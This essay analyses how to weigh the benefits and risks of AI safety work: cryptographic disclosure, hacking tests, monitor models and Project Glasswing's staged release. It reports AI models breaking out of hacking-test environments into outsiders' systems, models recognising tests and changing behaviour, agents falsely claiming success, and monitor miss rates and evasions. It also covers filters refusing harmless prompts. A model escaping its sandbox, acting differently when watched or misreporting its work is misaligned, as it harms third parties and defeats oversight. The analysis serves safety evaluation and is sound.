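HAWK, a digital signature method, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attack by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for around $100,000 in usage costs. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

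No production system used HAWK, so publishing the attack exposed nobody. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, and the designers withdrew HAWK. Wetmore (2026) concludes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation process worked as it should. Wetmore works for Entrust, which sells security products, but the conclusion seems right because all four terms of the benefit formula were favourable: there was a flaw, the model found it, the finding changed a decision, and the change came before anyone depended on the standard.

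The designers could also check the result easily, because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers a key. Mythos Preview's other main result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A dangerous finding may therefore exist for some time before anyone knows whether to act on it.

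In July Anthropic had asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use. A harder case than HAWK followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms, but urged a faster move to newer standards without these weaknesses.

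The main argument for withholding the details is that defenders need time. Programmers can often repair faulty software in days, but a flaw in the underlying mathematics means replacing the method wherever people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations have fewer engineers. Partial disclosure also gives defenders the most important instruction, to switch methods, without giving attackers a way to exploit the flaw.

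One argument for disclosing more is that secrecy may not last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third could do the same and might not tell anyone. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. That is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't settle how much to publish before people can protect themselves.

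Partial disclosure also created uncertainty. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, the US National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

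The Rupture Brief's larger concern is that, increasingly, only two companies and the officials they consult know where the internet's cryptography fails. The National Security Agency collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it could exploit an unpublished weakness for its own purposes. Nothing in the statement suggests that the agency has done so, but outsiders cannot check.

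A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose publication lets attackers start at once but frightens organisations into replacing the weak method at a steady rate over two years. The average system is then exposed for one year. If the companies withhold the details, replacement takes three years, and attackers can start only when they discover the weakness for themselves after *R* years. The average exposure is

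(3 − *R*)² ÷ 6 years.

If attackers need 18 months, this is about 0.4 years, and withholding is much better. If they need three months, it is about 1.3 years, and publishing is better. The two options are equal at about six and a half months. A developer therefore needs to estimate how far behind its most capable adversary is, an estimate it also needs to judge the marginal risk of a release. The model leaves out encrypted messages that attackers have already recorded, because replacing the method later cannot protect them.

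Thieves could also steal the details before anyone publishes them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop those models from helping others develop such attacks.

### The 2016 assessment of gain-of-function research

Biologists faced a similar problem a decade earlier. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, partly to learn which natural strains to watch for. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) is more than 1,000 pages long.

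Gryphon's analysts modelled the escape of modified and unmodified viruses from a laboratory to quantify how much worse an accident with a modified strain would be. The comparison showed which modifications would add most to the danger of an outbreak. It gave only relative risks, because the analysts judged that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone.

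They had even less basis for estimating how often someone would steal a virus or use one as a weapon. Instead they did a break-even calculation of how often malicious acts would have to occur to be as dangerous as accidents. They described the benefits in words, comparing the experiments with other ways of getting the same knowledge, and never calculated a net figure.

The results were enough to rank experiments and identify the worst ones for stricter controls, but not to settle whether the research should go ahead at all. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the most dangerous proposals case by case instead.

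AI testers have better data on accidents than Gryphon had. A laboratory worker may never notice a mild infection, but a developer can search millions of transcripts for a break-in months after it happened. The developer can also replay an incident with a different model, which virologists can't do with an outbreak. Data on benefits are as lacking for AI as they were for Gryphon. Nobody has estimated how many attacks OpenAI prevented by limiting access to Astra's hacking abilities, or how many it would have prevented without the tests.

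### Realistic tests and safe ones

The safest test is a questionnaire. One benchmark casts a model as a babysitter and asks whether it would keep the child safe or expose them to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about how an AI agent would act. An agent receives a long stream of messy information instead of a short description, has tools instead of a few set answers, and sees the results of each action before choosing the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard their evidence as preliminary, and their argument concerns what models tend to do, not what they can do. The limits of questionnaires are more obvious for hacking ability, since a model may be able to describe an attack but not carry it out.

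Realistic simulations create a hazard besides the damage a model can do with real access. The more convincing a simulated company is, the harder it is for a model to notice that it has reached a real one.

The next table compares three invented tests using the earlier formula, in which the benefit is 6*d* − 2. All break-ins have the same weight.

| Test | Dangerous abilities found, *d* | Benefit | Break-ins caused by testing | Net risk |
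|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 20% | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Realistic simulation, sealed and monitored | 70% | 2.2 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Live internet, not monitored | 80% | 2.8 | 2 | −0.8 |

The live test finds more, but it would be the best of the three only if it caused fewer than 0.7 break-ins. The questionnaire causes no break-ins but still does harm by creating false confidence.

Several precautions reduce the harm with little loss of realism. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to run tests without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Isolation is probably the most useful precaution, because it makes a run less likely to reach real systems whatever the model does. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.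 But OpenAI's models had no direct internet access, so isolation must also withstand a capable model that is trying to get around it.

Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable. In the fourth Anthropic incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's system. A solvable task and a working way to quit do not weaken a test of hacking ability. They also do not prevent all misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

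Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access"). In one experiment, researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start would probably lose its effect. Testers can repeat the instruction and add a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope.

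Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests while it put these measures in place, and OpenAI accepted that they would slow its research. Pausing tests also lowers the chance of finding a dangerous ability in time, unless the developer postpones the model's release.

Some tests need the live internet, and AISI now requires a specific justification for each one. The first few runs provide most of the information, while every run adds risk. If a model can carry out an attack in half of its attempts, five runs have a 97% chance of revealing this. At AISI's rate of 8.2% harmful runs, those five would include about 0.4 harmful ones on average. Finding an attack that works only 5% of the time, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 runs, of which about five would be harmful. A few closely supervised runs on the live internet can therefore be worthwhile for finding abilities that a model uses reliably,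 but a sealed simulation is better for finding rarer ones.

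## Monitor models

A monitor model works like a screening test for cancer. It looks for something rare among cases that are nearly all harmless, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Four quantities describe its performance:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags. The rest are misses.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that it flags.
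- The **base rate** is the share of all actions that are harmful.
- **Predictive value** is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

Suppose AI agents take one million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
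| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The predictive value is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%. If 1,000 of the actions were harmful, the same monitor would have a predictive value of 8%. Predictive value therefore depends on the agents as well as the monitor, and it falls as the agents become safer.

### How many false alarms one catch is worth

Whether 90 catches justify 9,999 false alarms depends on how bad a missed incident is compared with a false alarm. Decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical tests, makes that comparison explicit. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula

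net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

where *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would want the next step. A man who would have a biopsy if his chance of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = ¼. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, express the threshold as a number of acceptable false positives. At 10%, a patient accepts nine for each true positive.

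For a monitor, the threshold *p* is the lowest probability of harm at which an action is worth stopping. If catching one harmful action counts as 1, the harm of a false alarm is weighted at the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). As with net clinical benefit, a positive result favours the measure.

| Threshold probability | False alarms one catch is worth | Net benefit per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 90 − 10 = +80 |
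| 0.5% | 199 | 90 − 50 = +40 |
| 0.89% | 111 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 90 − 101 = −11 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 − 1,111 = −1,021 |

The monitor breaks even when one catch is worth 9,999 ÷ 90 ≈ 111 false alarms. At that point the threshold equals the predictive value, because net benefit is positive exactly when predictive value exceeds the threshold (Hoessly, 2026, *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*).

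Hoessly also warns that the result is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits. If a person spends ten minutes on each false alarm, 111 of them take 18.5 hours. A company would gladly spend that time to save a customer database, but not to save a draft, so it may need different thresholds for different kinds of action. False alarms are much less of a burden if no person has to read them. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for break-ins, the automated scan flagged more than a million transcripts for each harmful run the company knew about, but an AI model did the second reading.

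The company could also review every action. By Hoessly's reasoning, this is better than using the monitor only if the rate of harm among unflagged actions is above the threshold. That rate is 10 in 989,911, so catching one harmful action would have to be worth about 99,000 false alarms.

The same arithmetic can compare two settings of one monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A quick first check missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check to review the flagged actions raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, but cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. If 100 in a million actions were dangerous, the quick check alone would catch about ten more of them but raise 81,000 more false alarms, or 7,800 for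 each extra catch. The agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm, but the quick check alone would interrupt it about once in every 12 harmless actions.

### Harms outside the table

A monitor can do harm even if it never flags anything, because it reads private material. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system shows staff only the interactions that look problematic. This limits how much staff read without reducing the amount the monitor processes.

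A monitor can work better when it reads less. Anthropic's coding monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or the contents of files the agent opens. Adding these inputs made the monitor worse at spotting actions the user had not authorised. A separate filter still scans the files for planted instructions, so the design reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it.

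A monitor is another privileged system to secure. An attacker who took control of it might be able to read everything it reads, let harmful actions through or halt the company's work.

Decision curve analysis accounts for harms of this kind by subtracting a constant for the harm of the test itself. A doctor can set this constant by deciding how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfectly accurate. If the answer is 50, each test does 1/50 as much harm as finding a case does good. For the monitor, suppose the million actions take a year, the monitor adds a 2% yearly chance of a data leak, and the leak would be as bad as 1,000 missed incidents. The constant is then 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and net benefit at the 0.1% threshold falls from +80 to +60. If only 30 of the million actions were harmful, net benefit would be 27 − 10 − 20 = −3. A fixed harm is therefore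 more likely to outweigh the benefit of monitoring when agents rarely misbehave.

The formula already includes blocked legitimate work, but a single weight can hide how much the cases differ. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of a small language model. The share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. One of the blocked questions was "What is suicide?", which a person may badly need answered.

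A less strict version of the filter let the model answer borderline prompts and then checked the answers. It allowed 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the strict version refuses about 2,100 more harmless prompts for each extra harmful one it stops. The figure is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

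The harm from misplaced confidence is harder to quantify. People who trust a monitor may stop checking for themselves, and the loss depends on how well they checked before. Anthropic says its monitor is a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully read each one.

Few people seem to read approval requests carefully. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They probably took less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap between them and the monitor is very large.

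Risk compensation could offset some of that gain. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the monitor submit about 25% more code changes. If the number of agent actions rises in proportion, the monitor must cut average harm per action by more than 20% to reduce total harm.

### Overdiagnosis

Decision curve analysis counts every cancer found as a benefit. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can lead to surgery that doesn't help the patient. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive because the patient does have cancer. Doctors usually can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, but they can detect overdiagnosis across a group if screened people still have more diagnosed cancers than unscreened people many years later.

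A monitor overdiagnoses when it correctly flags a forbidden action that would have done no harm, such as deleting a backed-up file. If 40 of the 90 catches in the example are like this, net benefit at the 0.1% threshold halves to +40, and the monitor breaks even only if a useful catch is worth about 200 false alarms. Late catches reduce net benefit in the same way, because a monitor that reads the logs a day later can't stop the deletion.

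The comparison with cancer is imperfect because a harmless violation can reveal a fault that the developer can fix before it does damage, whereas an overdiagnosed patient gains nothing from the diagnosis. The harm from flagging a harmless violation also depends on the response. Making an agent try again is much less disruptive than suspending a customer's account.

### Measured error rates

Researchers have reported very different error rates for monitors, partly because they test them on different cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Asking a monitor for evidence often lowered one error rate and raised the other. For example, DeepSeek-V3's miss rate fell from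 17% to 13%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 53%.

The benchmark's even split between harmful and harmless actions makes predictive value look far better than it would be in use. Without the request for evidence, two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's flags were correct. If only 100 actions in a million were harmful, the same error rates would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms for each harmful action caught. Ordinary harmless actions are probably easier to recognise than those in the benchmark, which the researchers matched to harmful answers to the same tasks.

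Training monitors on known misbehaviour did not reliably help them detect new kinds. After a small model was trained on examples of insecure code, the share of such code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task.

Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a harmful action. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the monitors in three coding agents. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of projects without saying whose files it could delete. Under the benchmark's answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files.

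Claude Code's monitor let through 54% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The corresponding rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. Codex's monitor was therefore no better than chance, since it blocked 7% of forbidden actions and 10% of permitted ones.

In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything it had read. When the researchers gave the monitors the rules and resubmitted the same actions, the monitors missed between 8% and 26% of these 132 and blocked 2% or 3% of permitted actions. When the agents were given the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts. Clearer instructions may therefore prevent more harm than a better monitor, with fewer false alarms and no need to read private data.

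The results for Claude Code's monitor show how much the choice of cases matters, although the tests used different versions of it.

| Cases | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes, and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues: vague requests | 54% | 37% |
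| Yang, Zhou and colleagues: rules stated | 8% | 2% |

With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The true rate could be higher, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, which excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI also cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use, according to IT Brief UK.

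A monitor's miss rate can also fall without the monitor getting better at judging actions. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code's monitor a stronger model, its misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24. But the stronger model refused to judge any of the cases that reached its second check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

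A monitor need not be a large model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success on tasks they have failed. It reports that, for the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best AI judge.

### What three incidents can show

Anthropic also checked which monitors would have caught three of the four break-ins that its models carried out during hacking tests.

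| Monitor | Incidents caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking requests | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Claude Code's action monitor | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Offline monitor that reads records afterwards | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the check can't show which monitor is most sensitive. The incidents all involved the same outside partner, and if they were not independent, even these intervals are too narrow.

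The check also did not measure false alarms, because it included no harmless runs. This makes the hacking filters' perfect score much less impressive. They triggered on the instructions, which described an attack exercise, before the model had done anything. They would presumably also stop most legitimate hacking tests, and Anthropic leaves the filters out of such tests because they flag so much.

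Anthropic adds that its newer live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. It built them to detect models that escape their test environments, and if it designed them with these incidents in mind, the result is weak evidence that they will catch the next one. Vickers and colleagues describe how misleading it can be to test a model on the data used to build it. A model that predicts disease from 20 sets of random numbers will typically look moderately accurate on the 500 patients it was built from, but would be useless for anyone else.

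### Cases that adapt and errors that cluster

Unlike tumours, monitored behaviour can change in response to monitoring. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Sensitivity measured on last year's cases may therefore overstate sensitivity on this year's. In the example, if sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%, net benefit at the 0.5% threshold drops from +40 to zero, while harmless users still face 9,999 false alarms.

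Tests with a fixed set of attacks can't rule this out. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest agents with planted instructions succeeded while the monitor was on. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so the bound could be as high as 4%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, and neither bound applies to an attacker who optimises against the current one.

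Repeated testing with new attacks is more informative. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had evaded the monitor and withheld another set. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, which caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Adding a second test, the usual remedy, helps less when the two tests' errors are correlated. Suppose a company adds a second monitor with the same error rates and stops any action that either one flags. If their errors are independent, catches rise from 90 to 99 and false alarms roughly double, which means 1,100 extra false alarms per extra catch. If the new monitor misses eight of the ten actions that the old one misses, catches rise only to 92. Monitors built on the same underlying model seem especially likely to miss the same actions.

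Errors can also cluster in time if all copies of a monitor fail together. One monitor might miss about ten harmful actions in every million, while another might miss none for nine million actions and then all 100 in the next million. Their average sensitivity is the same, but a company can probably recover from ten deleted databases more easily than from 100 at once. Net benefit is an average, so it does not capture this difference.

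### A trial of net effect

Anthropic has compared harm with and without its monitor in real use. Among coding sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose which mode to work in, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. Anthropic would have found the same percentages if 24 sessions in each mode had done serious harm and the safety system had flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 monitored ones.

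Cancer screening trials avoid these problems by inviting a random half of the participants for screening and comparing deaths, not cancers found. A similar trial of a monitor could work as follows:

1. **Randomise whole organisations.** Agents in one company share files and accounts, so a harmful action by an unmonitored agent could affect a monitored one.
2. **Use three groups.** One has a working monitor, one has a monitor that records its verdicts without blocking anything, and one has none. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of blocking. The third is necessary because a silent monitor still reads private data and can still leak it.
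3. **Count harm the same way in every group.** Auditors who don't know which group a company is in should review a random sample of its work, and also record leaks, lost hours and abandoned tasks. Counting the monitor's own flags would make the monitored groups look worse.
4. **Run it long enough for people to adapt.** Staff in the first group should know about the monitor, as they would in normal use, so that the result includes any misplaced confidence or extra risk-taking.

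The silent group raises an ethical problem because the monitor would record serious harm without preventing it. The trial could block the most dangerous actions in every group, but it would then measure the monitor's effect only on lesser harms. Rare harms would also be hard to measure. If a serious incident occurs once in ten million actions, a group would need 100 million actions to produce about ten incidents. Even with random assignment, attackers who move from monitored companies to unmonitored ones could make the monitor look better than it is. Assigning whole industries or regions would reduce that bias but leave far fewer units to compare.

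## Staged releases

A staged release reduces harm only if the defenders who get a model first put protection in place before attackers have something equivalent. The head start ends when the developer releases the model to everyone, or sooner if attackers build, buy or steal a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay*, gives the chance that defenders finish in time:

chance = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*)).

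Here *τ* is the planned length of the head start in years, *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers acquire a substitute. The average wait is one divided by the rate. If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds only slightly more often. Doubling the defenders' rate would raise the chance to 20%. With Commey's baseline rates (*μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time.

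The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. Because OpenAI worried about misuse, it released smaller versions first and published the largest one 264 days after the announcement. GPT-2 gave defenders nothing specific to repair during that time. A head start has a clearer purpose when a model finds flaws in software, because defenders can repair them before the wider release.

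### Project Glasswing

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for giving defenders better access to an AI system than attackers have. The more dangerous the system, the fewer people get access, and priority goes to defenders who can keep the system secure and whose work protects many others.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 it announced that 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, had access to the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 organisations it did not name. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed in June. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged the project with its Cyber Verification Program into three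 tiers of access. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers did not get access either.

The value of the head start and the marginal risk of Mythos Preview both depend on how far the model was ahead of others. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others do. Mythos Preview did lead in a US government test, but the test measured the ability to exploit flaws, not find them. On a scale of how often a model achieves its attack goals, it scored 57, compared with 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

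### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on Glasswing. Mosk counted the flaws that became public each month in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared 13 firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in disclosures at firms without access from the change at firms with access. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and anything that affected all firms equally in a given month. The method assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate in both groups if Glasswing had not happened.

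Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms. This was about 36 extra disclosures a month per firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that firms were reporting new discoveries rather than clearing out old ones. Firms credited about 32 flaws a month each to their own security teams, up from about 4.

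Several checks support the result. An imaginary launch a year earlier shows no effect, and no single firm accounts for the increase. Statistical tests designed for small numbers of treated firms also find it very unlikely to be chance. But the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, for three reasons:

- **Other AI models.** Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change from that month, the effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. This may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and the adjustment credits that month to the earlier model.
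- **The comparison group.** Five Chinese firms, mostly makers of routers and other devices, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also restricts what firms and researchers can disclose. Mosk finds no sign that disclosure practices changed around the launch. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase is only about 40%, but that comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June.
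- **Selection.** Anthropic chose the partners. They are among the world's largest software makers, and some may have been about to expand their search for flaws anyway.

### Why the exploited share fell but the count did not

Publishing a flaw helps people fix it but also shows attackers where to look, so Mosk checked how many of the disclosed flaws attackers used. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.92 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly.

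Both can be true because early access increased the number of disclosures. The next table applies Mosk's figures to all 13 firms, under the assumption that attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

| | Before access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 380 | 850 |
| Flaws exploited within a month | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Share exploited | 1.42% | 0.64% |

The share falls by 0.78 points even if no attacks are prevented, so dilution alone could explain most of the drop. Much of the drop was in zero-days, which are flaws already under attack when they become public. Scanning code lowers that share almost automatically, because it usually finds flaws nobody has used yet, whereas firms often discover zero-days by noticing an attack.

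The number of attacks measures harm better than the ratio of attacks to disclosures. The safety measure itself raises disclosures, so the ratio can fall even if the number of attacks does not. Overdiagnosis is misleading in the same way in cancer screening, where it raises the share of patients who survive for five years even if just as many people die of cancer.

Even the count is a rough measure, since an exploited flaw may affect one company or thousands. It is also imprecise. Too few exploited Chinese flaws came to light to compare counts, so Mosk used the 26 large non-Chinese firms, which leaves only two months of disclosures after the launch. Mosk estimates that the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third, with a 95% interval from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk concludes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks. This is true of the three-month figures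 but not of flaws exploited within one month, for which the interval extends to a 164% rise.

The main benefit may come later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. If attackers would eventually have found and exploited 1% of these, each month of early access stops them from exploiting about five flaws, roughly as many as they now exploit within a month of publication. Nobody knows the real percentage. The benefit also depends on how quickly customers install the repairs, which Mosk could not observe.

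There are also signs of a countervailing risk. The number of Glasswing flaws with public attack code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers did not noticeably increase their use of that code within three months, but customers who have not installed the fixes remain exposed to it.

### Researchers and firms without access

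Large software companies pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, who now had to compete with company teams using Mythos Preview. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers did not become less active overall.

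The effect is small in absolute terms. Researchers who had worked mainly on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. Still, the effect suggests that some of the benefit spilled over to firms without access. The study doesn't show what happened to researchers' incomes.

Excluding firms is unfair mostly to their customers. A household with a Chinese-made router had no say in Anthropic's policy, but it may face more danger if attackers turn to products whose makers lack the best tools. Mosk's data can't yet show whether this is happening, because they end less than seven months after the launch. For the Chinese products that attackers exploit, the first evidence of exploitation typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public.

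Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. The main argument for the restriction is that a model able to find flaws in a firm's own products can also find them in other people's. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. Anthropic could search widely used Chinese products itself and report the flaws to their makers. This would protect some of the makers' customers without sharing the model, although the ministry would also learn of the flaws.

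Favouring the largest firms that Anthropic could legally include is easier to defend, because a single repair by Microsoft can protect millions of people who would never have used Mythos Preview. The same repair does not protect a hospital that relies on software its own staff wrote, so an analyst should still calculate separate totals for defenders with and without access.

### The repair backlog

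Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month, and that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, so publishing the first month's discoveries at that rate would take about 21 months. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, which makes the comparison loose, but the gap is large.

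The data are better for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, because Anthropic publishes a running count. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
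| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, so clearing the November backlog at that pace would take nearly four years.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an even lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck used the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings, while the 629 comes from the summary on the same site. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the summary showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic needs to explain the difference, but most reported flaws remain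 unpatched by either count.

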